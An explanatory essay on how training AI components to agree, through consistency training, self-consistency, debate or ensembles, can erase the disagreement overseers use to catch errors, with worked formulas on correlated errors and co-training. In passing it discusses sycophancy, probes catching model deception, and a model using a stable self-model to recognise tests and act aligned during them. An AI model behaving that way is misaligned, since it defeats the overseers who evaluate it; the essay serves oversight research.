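# Training AI Components to Agree and the Loss of Independent Evidence

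## What it means to train components to agree, and why overseers look for disagreement

Many methods of training artificial intelligence systems reward the parts of a system for reaching the same conclusion. The parts may be layers of one neural network, several networks that vote, repeated answers from one chatbot, or copies of a model that debate a question. A *component* here is any part whose conclusion someone can read separately, and an *agreement objective* is a training loss or reward that improves when two or more conclusions match. Developers use these objectives because they often make a system more accurate and more consistent when inputs are reworded, and because many of them don't require known correct answers. But an *overseer*, the person or program that decides whether to trust an output, uses disagreement between components to find errors. Training that removes the disagreement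 may also remove the errors, or it may leave them in place without the disagreement that would have revealed them.

### The components

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the stack are called *activations*. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and the model finishes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can find out what information an activation carries by replacing it with another. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If a researcher overwrites activations at one layer with those from "Rome is the capital of" and the answer changes to "Italy",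 those activations held the link between city and country.

Layers and attention heads output activations, not words, so researchers read them by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as truth. Each probe in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) works on a single attention head. It computes p = sigmoid(θ · x), where x is the head's output and θ is a list of learned weights. The sigmoid function converts the weighted sum θ · x into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is true.

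Other components give answers of their own. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, whose predictions a developer averages or puts to a vote. The models differ because their training started from different random numbers or used different data. Repeated sampling gets many answers from one model. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. The popular method described in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* samples several answers and returns the most frequent one, called the *modal answer*.

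In debate, copies of a model argue about a question. In one version, used for oversight, two copies defend opposite answers before a human judge. The aim, according to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, is to let people supervise a model's truthfulness in fields they do not fully understand. In another version, there is no judge, and the copies read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, often toward a shared answer.

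### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers use the words agreement and consistency for three different things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

Different components can agree with each other, as when two ensemble members give the same label, a probe on a middle layer gives the same result as the model's output, or two debaters end on the same answer. This is the kind of agreement closest to the ordinary idea of a second opinion. The experiments test it in ensembles trained together, in layers, heads and probes inside one network, and in debaters rewarded for consensus or for winning.

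A single model can also agree with itself across samples from the same prompt. A developer can return the most common answer, or go further and train the model on it. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* introduces a method that trains a model to prefer recurring answers to ones that don't recur. The new problems it trains on have no answer key, so the model's own answers provide the training target, called a *pseudo-label*. The experiments on models trained on their own majority answer use this kind of training.

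A single model can also be trained to agree with itself across prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an arithmetic example. A plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In an altered prompt, the user says they believe the answer is 14 and asks the model to confirm it. The developer records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the altered one. A variant instead trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to resemble those on the plain one. The experiments on models trained to respond alike across prompts test these methods.

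*Consistency training* means training for agreement across samples or prompts without using correct answers as labels. Africa and Mani write the objective as the average of a distance d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)), where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling from the model, and f is the output or internal state that the developer compares. Training lowers this average. The formula has no term for the right answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer under every presentation scores zero, the best possible score.

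How much evidence an overseer could lose when components are trained to agree depends on the kind of component. Ten samples from one model share every weight, so their agreement was only modest evidence before that training. Agreement between two separately trained models can be stronger evidence, although *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) notes that a consensus of nearly identical models would offer little beyond repeated sampling from one.

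### How overseers use disagreement

The simplest use of disagreement is to decide which cases to escalate. In the grading pipeline of *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently assess each case as *checkers* (models, components or probes whose verdicts an overseer compares). Only cases where the three differ on at least one label go to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra.

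Some disagreements deserve a person's attention more than others. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) put five copies of one model on a content-moderation panel, with instructions that stress harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Each copy votes to keep or remove a comment and gives its reasons. They then sort the comments by whether at least four votes match and by how similar the reasons are. Split votes with similar reasons suggest that the copies interpret the comment the same way but weigh the considerations differently, and these comments most need a human decision. Split votes with dissimilar reasons may come from missing context or noise. When the votes match but the reasons differ, different lines of reasoning have led to the same conclusion. Comments on which both votes and reasons match are candidates for automatic handling, though Wawer and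 Chudziak grant that copies of one model may share blind spots. Errors from a shared blind spot could easily fall in this last group, which no person would review.

Overseers also treat scattered answers as a sign of low confidence. They might draw ten answers to a question and use the share that agree as a score. If nine match, the answer passes, but if there are six different answers, the question goes back for checking. This method misses confident errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) states that agreement certifies a property of the model's answer distribution, which is different from correctness. To catch confident errors, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model, which scores the first model's answer without generating its own. If the second model assigns the words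 of that answer a low probability, the overseer flags a likely mistake.

A third practice is to ask a model whether a statement is true, probe its activations for the same judgment, and compare the two verdicts, which sometimes differ. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted the mismatches into three classes: confabulation, where the output is definite but the probe's result is uncertain; deception, where the two confidently contradict each other; and heterogeneity, where each is more accurate on different inputs. So a mismatch need not mean that the model is lying. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the probe does better mainly on questions built on popular misconceptions, where the model confidently asserts the wrong answer and its output distribution doesn't reveal the error.

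In all these uses, the overseer learns more from a mismatch than from a match. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls agreement weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults, and disagreement strong evidence that something is worth checking. In its example, a faulty translation had already passed as correct and was discovered by accident, only because a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result on one unit.

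### Correction and copying

Suppose two reviewers check the same file. If each reports before they talk, their manager knows to look again when they disagree. If they confer first, they submit the same verdict, and the manager can't tell from it whether one reviewer corrected a real mistake that the other had pointed out or simply gave way.

Breast cancer screening is a large-scale example. Two readers examine each mammogram, and a third arbitrates when they disagree. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement as the European standard. In England, the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared hidden with visible decisions across 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests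 at her first screening, the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 74.7% if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, the probability was about 2.3% either way. Second readers thus conformed to the first reader's decision only when it was to recall, and each extra agreement could mean that a woman's case skipped arbitration.

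The results suggest that the extra agreement came from copying rather than correction. If the first readers' decisions had drawn attention to real tumours, the extra recalls should have turned up extra cancers. They apparently did not. The detection rate was 0.86% with visible decisions and 0.88% with hidden ones, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20.6% with visible decisions and 22.1% with hidden ones. However, the hiding was not randomly assigned, and the centres probably differed in other ways, since first readers, who have no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. Even this tentative conclusion required biopsy results and could not have been drawn from the readers' forms alone.

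How readily a second reviewer defers also depends on who reviewed first. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave radiologists the marks of an earlier reader, either a colleague or a commercial AI system. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague. They also dismissed thirteen correct AI marks, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

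Components trained with an agreement objective are like reviewers who confer. Training compares two components' conclusions and adjusts one or both components to narrow the gap. The system improves if the mistaken component moves toward the correct one. But training reduces the gap regardless of which component is correct, so the correct one may move instead when the mistaken component is more confident or the mistaken answer is more common.

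Components can also come to agree without any contact. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) defines disagreement as the expected squared difference between the predictions of two models trained on independent samples, without coordination. It proves that for several common training methods, disagreement falls to zero as a setting grows, such as the number of steps in gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by many small additions. This measure compares the models only with each other, so two models with zero disagreement can still make the same mistake.

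### The proposal to optimise for consistency, and the worry about it

Pres and colleagues make the most general case for agreement objectives. They argue that standard training scores each answer separately, while many failures show up only when answers are compared. Their leading example is sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user. Each reply may look sensible alone, but comparing replies shows that they shift with the opinion the user expressed. Their remedy is a consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), which in its simplest form equals 0 when the answers y₁ and y₂ to two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, stand in the required relation and −1 when they do not. The developer adds its average, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary training objective. The relation can be sameness, but it can also require a model to reject whatever contradicts a fact it has learned, or to describe its own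 behaviour accurately. Pres and colleagues propose training against specific inconsistencies that cause harm, rather than for perfect consistency.

They raise many objections themselves. The framework may only replace the difficulty of specifying good behaviour with that of specifying good relations. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than producing consistent answers. A model may also satisfy φ in useless ways, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. Consistency may make a model rigid where a task calls for flexibility, and they leave that question open. They also concede that hand-designed structure has often performed worse than scaling up, but argue that their method constrains only the model's behaviour and not its architecture.

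Their conceptual objections are more serious. If human feedback defines φ, models can game it, and people are easily persuaded by plausible explanations. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also favour a stable internal picture of "who I am", which could help a model recognise when it is being tested and act aligned during the test. A commenter on the forum post *llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* similarly worries that future AIs are dangerous largely because they are coherent, and would keep such training out of production systems. Pres and colleagues answer that consistent models that reliably describe their own behaviour are likely to be "more amenable to oversight, not less". Such a model might report a deceptive intent, and a deceptive strategy becomes harder to sustain as more answers have to be consistent with each other.

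The list leaves out the overseer, who relies on inconsistency to find problems. Sycophancy came to light because somebody compared a model's answers across prompts. Once a developer has trained a model on that comparison, the model passes whichever answer it gives, so a model that tells every user 7 and a model that tells every user 14 both pass. Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness". They hypothesise that consistency training should tend to reduce bad behaviour that varies with wording, but may strengthen bad behaviour that is stable. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes the result for groups of AI agents. Every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence, none raises a flag, and the failure looks to an overseer like successful corroboration.

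The reply from Pres and colleagues does not fully answer this worry, because it concerns a different oversight tool. A model whose self-descriptions fit its behaviour gives an overseer a new source of information. But an overseer who compares two checkers needs them to have *independent errors*, meaning that once the truth is fixed, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Training could make a model's self-descriptions fit its behaviour while also making the checkers' errors less independent.

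## What agreement between two checkers can prove

When one checker accepts a claim and another rejects it, an overseer knows without an answer key that one of them is wrong. Agreement does not show whether either is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates this with two experts taking a test. If their answers differ, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, "no possible evaluation can be excluded", and both may have got everything right or everything wrong.

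Contradictions between one model's answers to related questions also reveal errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses them to test systems that people cannot grade directly. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. In Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, although neither can affect who is winning. They add that a model that passes such checks may still have errors.

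How much a match is worth therefore depends on how often the checkers make the same mistake.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) expresses this as a formula that covers only false claims. E₁ is 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects the claim, and E₂ is defined the same way for the second checker. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The *false-agreement* rate, FA, is the share of false claims that both checkers accept. It equals the average of E₁E₂, since this product is 1 only when both checkers err.

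The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. Their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Putting these together gives

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the two checkers' errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from their tendency to err on the same claims.

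Here r describes errors on false claims, not verdicts on all claims. The distinction matters because two competent checkers accept most true claims and reject most false ones, so their verdicts often match even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose half the claims are true and each checker independently errs on 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The correlation between their verdicts is then 0.64, while the correlation between their errors is zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this effect in repeated judgments from single models. Two reasoning models seemed to have much more correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappeared once the calculation treated correct and incorrect items separately.

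Even without knowing r, the error rates put limits on false agreement:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two checkers can share no more errors than the more accurate one makes. They are certain to share some errors only if their error rates add up to more than 1, because there are then too few false claims for every error to fall on a different one.

*Coverage* measures how useful the second opinion is. It is the share of the more accurate checker's errors that the other checker exposes by disagreeing:

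C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 10% × 5% = 0.5% of false claims, and coverage is 90%. If the weaker checker also makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%, and coverage is zero. The same two error rates therefore allow a tenfold difference in how many false claims get past the overseer. A correlation of r = 0.3 already raises false agreement to about 2.5% and lowers coverage to about 51%.

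Correlations are also harder to interpret when the error rates differ. In this example r cannot exceed 0.69, because the weaker checker always makes some errors that the better one does not. For this pair, a correlation of 0.6 would mean coverage of only about 12%, even though it may sound moderate. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report r as a fraction of the largest value that the two error rates permit.

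Greater accuracy can outweigh a loss of independence, though. Suppose a checker that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims needs a partner. With a partner that wrongly accepts 5%, and a correlation of r = 0.3 between their errors, the pair lets about 2.5% of false claims through. With a fully independent partner that wrongly accepts 30%, the pair lets 3% through. Training that makes checkers both more accurate and more alike can therefore reduce or increase the number of false claims that pass both. Gorbett and colleagues found that chance overlap and correlation each contributed roughly half of the false agreement in the models they measured.

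### What agreement training does to the count

Suppose a developer now trains the two checkers to agree, and the weaker one learns to copy the stronger. Both then accept the same 5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the counts change as follows.

| | Independent errors | After agreement training |
|---|---|---|
| First checker accepts | 100 | 50 |
| Second checker accepts | 50 | 50 |
| Both accept, so the claim slips through | 5 | 50 |
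| Only one accepts, so the overseer sees a flag | 140 | 0 |
| Both reject | 855 | 950 |

After the training, ten times as many false claims go undetected, coverage has dropped from 90% to zero, and the 14% of false claims that used to raise a flag no longer do. Tests of each checker alone would still suggest that the training succeeded, because the first checker's error rate has halved and the second's is unchanged.

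How bad this is depends on what happens to the flagged claims. The comparison of 5 errors with 50 assumes that someone reviews all 140 flagged claims correctly. If reviewers catch only half, 70 get through along with the original 5, and the trained pair does better, with 50 errors to 75. The two systems break even when reviewers catch about 68% of the flagged false claims. Training also saves the work of reviewing flags. If nobody reviews flags and the system follows the first checker, training cuts the errors from 100 to 50. Training hurts systems in which people or stronger models act well on disagreement.

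With perfect reviewers, the trained pair breaks even only if its shared error rate falls to 0.5%. That is a tenth of the better checker's original rate and a twentieth of the weaker one's. The requirement is looser if training leaves some independence. When both checkers have the same error rate p, the formula becomes FA = p² + r p(1 − p), and the overseer can solve it for the p that keeps false agreement at 0.5%:

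| Error correlation after training | Error rate each checker may have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, the overseer is better off only if both checkers become more accurate than the better one was before training. If a developer reports the accuracy gain without the correlation, the overseer can't tell whether training helped.

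### Proving shared errors without an answer key

Computing false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but often nobody knows this in the settings where oversight matters most. Gorbett and colleagues measure some false agreement without labels by pairing each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One pair consists of the statements "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Each checker judges the two statements separately.

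A checker that accepts two contradictory statements must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs on which this happens. The rate of false agreement cannot be lower than this floor, which the overseer can compute without labels.

A checker can also accept the false statement and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The two verdicts are still consistent with each other, so an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell a flip from a correct pair of verdicts.

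In one example, two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement on 10 of them. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor is 6%. The other 4 pairs are flips, which look like agreement on the truth. In mixed cases, one checker contradicts itself and the other flips, so the overseer knows that the first made a mistake but cannot tell whether the second did.

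Suppose we extend the example with 80 other pairs on which both checkers accept only the true statement. The checkers now accept at least one statement in common on 90 of the 100 pairs. Without the labels, the overseer can conclude from the verdicts only that the two share an error on between 6 and 90 pairs. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range without further assumptions. Wherever both checkers accept the same single statement, swapping which statement is true would turn a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing the verdicts the overseer sees. The usual extra assumption is that errors are independent, but agreement training gives an overseer reason to doubt that.

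The floor also depends on well-formed pairs. If both statements in a pair are true, accepting both is correct, but the floor would count it as a shared error. This is a practical concern for a deployed system, which would have to generate its own complements.

Since contradictions are easy to find, a developer may want to train them away. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a training objective for probes that penalizes contradictions. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and the probe estimates the probability that each is true, p⁺ and p⁻. One part of the loss, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A second part, the square of the smaller probability, discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features of a model's activations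 other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Suppose the probe starts by giving both texts a probability of 0.9. The first part of the loss is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. Training can remove this by lowering either probability to 0.1. The probe becomes right if the false text's probability is lowered, but if the true text's is lowered, it becomes wrong about both texts and no contradiction remains to reveal the error. The total loss is 0.01 in both cases, so the objective doesn't favor the correct outcome.

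*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in general. For any rule that assigns yes or no to questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe that follows the rule on one text and gives the opposite verdict on the other achieves the best possible loss. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, and that could be truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and trained probes that were supposed to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

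The same ambiguity affects the 100 pairs. Training until neither checker contradicts itself removes the 6 double acceptances. If both checkers learn to reject the false statement in those pairs, false agreement falls from 10% to 4%. If both learn to reject the true one instead, false agreement stays at 10%, and each checker makes two mistakes on each of those pairs instead of one. The floor is zero in both cases, so an overseer who tracked it during training would see the same improvement.

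Training with truth labels does not completely remove the problem. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on labelled data, using either both statements of each pair or just one. In seven of eight comparisons, the floor detected a smaller share of the false agreement between probes trained on both statements than between probes trained on one.

A consistency score can still be informative as long as nobody optimises it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that predict world events. Models that made more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the checks. Paleka and colleagues then built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its forecasts until they satisfy chosen rules. The forecasts became more consistent under those rules, but not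 under rules left out of the adjustment, and they did not become more accurate. The system adjusts answers after the model has given them and involves no training, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement objectives. But it does distinguish consistency that comes from knowing the answer from consistency that somebody has imposed.

### When a majority answer must be right

Agreement can prove more when a question has many possible wrong answers. A model that is guessing at a sum will probably give scattered answers, so if most of its samples land on the same number, something other than guessing has produced it. Khanbayov and Kurban, in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this intuition into a theorem.

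Let P(a*) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer a*, and let β be the probability of its most common wrong answer. The spread of the wrong answers is at level L if

β ≤ (1 − P(a*)) / L.

In other words, no single wrong answer has more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. If the modal answer is wrong, its share of the answers, β, is at most (1 − P(a*))/L, which is at most 1/L. So a modal answer with a share above 1/L must be correct.

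If L is 2, any answer with more than half the samples is correct, and if L is 3, more than a third is enough. If L is 1, a single wrong answer may account for all the error, so the threshold is 100% and no amount of agreement proves an answer correct. For yes-or-no claims, L is always 1 because there is only one wrong verdict, so the theorem can't help an overseer whose checkers only accept or reject.

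For example, a model answering a question with three possible answers gives the correct one with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.3. The wrong answers have a total probability of 0.7, so L = 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the threshold is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. The model's most common answer is wrong, but its share of 0.4 is below the threshold, so an overseer who accepts only answers above the threshold would rightly send the question back.

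Next, a developer trains the model to agree with its own most common answer, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If the overseer still uses a threshold of 0.57, the wrong answer passes. The theorem remains true, but L is no longer 1.75. With 0.9 of the probability on one wrong answer, L can be at most 1.11, so the correct threshold is at least 0.9, and the wrong answer does not exceed it. The old threshold was valid only because the errors were spread out, and training raised agreement by concentrating them. Khanbayov and Kurban also fine-tuned a chart-reading model on its own majority answers. On kinds of chart held out of the training, the model agreed with itself more while its accuracy fell.

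An overseer cannot compute L during use, because its definition refers to the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban propose estimating L on questions with a known key and then applying the threshold to questions without one. This works only if the errors on the new questions are at least as spread out as those on the old. Each question also has its own L, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst of them, so an estimate of the typical L is not enough. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the median L on questions with a wrong modal answer was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, and for more than a quarter of those questions L was exactly 1.

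Agreement itself is also hard to measure. The theorem concerns the true probability of the modal answer, but an overseer sees only a few samples. The most frequent answer in a small sample leads partly by chance, so its share tends to be too high. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of a model whose four possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The measured modal share is on average 0.17 above the true value of 0.5 with two samples and 0.04 above it with eight.

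They suggest measuring the fraction of pairs of samples that match instead. Whatever the number of samples, the expected value of this fraction is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never larger than the true modal share. Comparing the fraction with 1/L is therefore conservative, apart from sampling noise. Both measurements assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, which suits repeated answers from a single model better than answers from a panel of different models.

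### Adding more checkers

With a larger panel, an overseer may want one number for how much independent evidence it provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the *effective number of votes*, a formula from survey statistics, for panels of language models. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it in a few steps. Suppose n checkers each err with probability p, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average error has n variance terms of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariance terms of r p(1 − p), all divided by n². That comes to

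p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent checkers the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent checkers whose average would vary as much as that of the real panel:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten checkers are worth ten independent votes if their pairwise correlation r is 0, 5.3 if r is 0.1, 1.8 if r is 0.5, and one if r is 1. As the number of checkers grows, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at r = 0.1, even a committee of a thousand is worth only about ten independent voters.

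The derivation assumes that all checkers have the same error rate and that all pairs have the same correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when error variances differ, the formula no longer gives the true ratio of variances for raw errors. Kohli tests the assumption of equal correlations by also calculating the number from the largest eigenvalue of the full table of correlations, a method that does not assume they are equal.

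The formula also doesn't measure how accurate the checkers are. Two checkers that accept claims by independent coin flips have an effective number of votes of 2, the maximum for a pair, but they jointly accept a quarter of all false claims. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) emphasises that the formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right either. That depends on how the errors cluster, which the average correlation doesn't capture.

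*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models three voters who share an accuracy that varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 97.2% when errors are independent, 95.3% at a correlation of 0.1, 91.2% at 0.5, and 90% at 1, the same as a single voter.

Even at the same correlation, the results differ if members share errors in other ways. In *Odds Law*, the chance that a very large panel's majority is wrong equals the share of situations in which the average member is more likely wrong than right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a panel whose members sometimes all copy one verdict and otherwise judge independently, and finds that the effective number of votes does not cap the gain from voting. The three panels below illustrate these results. All have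 an average error rate of 10% and an error correlation of 0.1, so their effective number of votes cannot exceed ten.

| How the panel's errors cluster | Majority error in a very large panel |
|---|---|
| One claim in 11 is hard, and each checker errs on it with probability 40%; on other claims, 7% | 0% |
| On one claim in 10, all checkers copy a single verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time | 1% |
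| One claim in 41 is misleading, and each checker errs on it with probability 70%; on other claims, 8.5% | 2.4% |

Most checkers still get the hard claims in the first panel right, so a large enough vote will give the correct answer. On a misleading claim, which most checkers get wrong, adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely. Hossain and colleagues describe a related problem where errors concentrate in a subgroup of the panel, and the average correlation can go down while the majority becomes less reliable.

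The worst outcome for an overseer who looks for disagreement is a panel that is unanimously wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together on about 5 items in 100 million when their errors are independent, about 5 in 10,000 when the simulation's correlation setting is 0.2, and about 150 in 10,000 when it is 0.5. Splits with at least two advisers on each side also become rarer as correlation rises, falling from about 95% of items with independent errors to 82.5% at 0.2 and 63% at 0.5.

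## When agreement is a sound training signal: the theory of co-training and ensembles

Training on agreement provably works in a setting called co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) for tasks with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their task was to identify course home pages among the web pages of university computer science departments. Each page has two descriptions, or *views*: the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. One classifier uses only the words on the page, and another uses only the words in the links.

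### How two classifiers label data for each other

Blum and Mitchell started with 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages, and 776 unlabelled ones. Training then went in rounds:

1. Train the page classifier and the link classifier on all the pages labelled so far.
2. From a pool of 75 unlabelled pages, let each classifier label the one page it most confidently takes for a course page and the three it most confidently takes for something else.
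3. Add these pages to the labelled set, with the labels the classifiers gave them, and refill the pool.

After 30 rounds, the page classifier's error rate was 6.2%, compared with 12.9% when trained on only the 12 labelled pages. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities gave an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% using the labelled pages alone. These figures are averages over five random splits of one small dataset. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%.

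People supplied only the first 12 labels. The gain came from pages that were easy to classify from one view but hard from the other. A link with the words "my advisor", for example, probably leads to a faculty member's page. A link classifier that has learned this can label the page, and the page classifier can then learn which words such pages contain.

### Why independent views make the labels useful

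The theory assumes two conditions. Each view must be *sufficient*, meaning that some rule could determine the class from that view alone. The views must also be *independent given the class*. For example, once you know that a page is a course page, reading it doesn't help you guess the wording of the links that point to it. Blum and Mitchell thought independence was somewhat plausible, since different people write the page and the link, but they also took their theorem as evidence that real data rarely satisfy this condition.

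Independence turns one classifier's mistakes into random noise for the other. Suppose the link classifier is right on 70% of the pages in each class, and a candidate page classifier has error rate e. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.7(1 − e) + 0.3e = 0.7 − 0.4e.

The match is highest when e is zero. A learner that looks for the page classifier with the best match will therefore find the correct one, even though 30% of its training labels are wrong. Blum and Mitchell prove a general version. If the views are independent given the class, and this type of page rule can be learned despite random labelling errors, a learner can start with a classifier only slightly better than chance and reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled data.

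*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) gives a bound on the error rate that justifies using agreement itself as the objective. The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the views are independent given the class, and that each classifier uses only its own view. It doesn't require each view alone to be enough to determine the class, and it allows the classifiers to abstain.

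The bound uses only unlabelled data. Take the examples that the link classifier puts in class i and on which the page classifier has an opinion. Let mᵢ be the share of them that the page classifier puts in some other class, and let sᵢ be an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complicated rules. Then compute

gᵢ = 1 − 2mᵢ − 2sᵢ.

If gᵢ is positive for every class, then with high probability the page classifier's error rate on examples that truly belong to class i, leaving out those on which it abstains, is at most

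(mᵢ + sᵢ) / gᵢ.

With a very large sample, sᵢ is close to zero. The error rate is then at most 5.6% with a 5% mismatch. The bound rises to 33% with a 20% mismatch, and at 50% there is no bound.

The proof relies on independent views having only the class in common. Any information the two classifiers' outputs share must come from the class, so if they agree widely, both must be tracking it. But agreement can't show whether they have the right names for the classes, because a pair that labels every course page "other" and every non-course page "course" agrees just as often as a correct pair. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a swap of names, and Dasgupta and colleagues use a small number of labelled examples to match names to classes.

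A short calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers each err at rate e in both classes, and their errors have correlation r. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens on a share

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

of the examples. If they disagree on 10% of examples and are better than chance, their error rate is 5.3% when r is 0 and 11.3% when r is 0.5. When r is 0.8, the same 10% is what two classifiers at 50%, no better than coin flips, would produce.

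An agreement objective lowers d, which can happen because e falls or because r rises. In co-training with independent views, neither classifier can learn to copy the other's mistakes within a class, because its own view contains no information about where those mistakes are. Nothing similar stops layers of one network, or debaters who read each other's answers, from learning to copy each other's mistakes.

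### Agreement that carries no information

Two classifiers that label every page "not a course page" always agree but have learned nothing. This can happen even when the views are independent given the class, because constant outputs have no variation to correlate. Blum and Mitchell point out that, under this independence, only four pairs of yes-or-no rules agree on every example: the correct pair, its reverse, and the two pairs that give a constant answer. Requiring perfect agreement therefore narrows a huge set of possible pairs to four, and a few labeled examples can identify the correct one.

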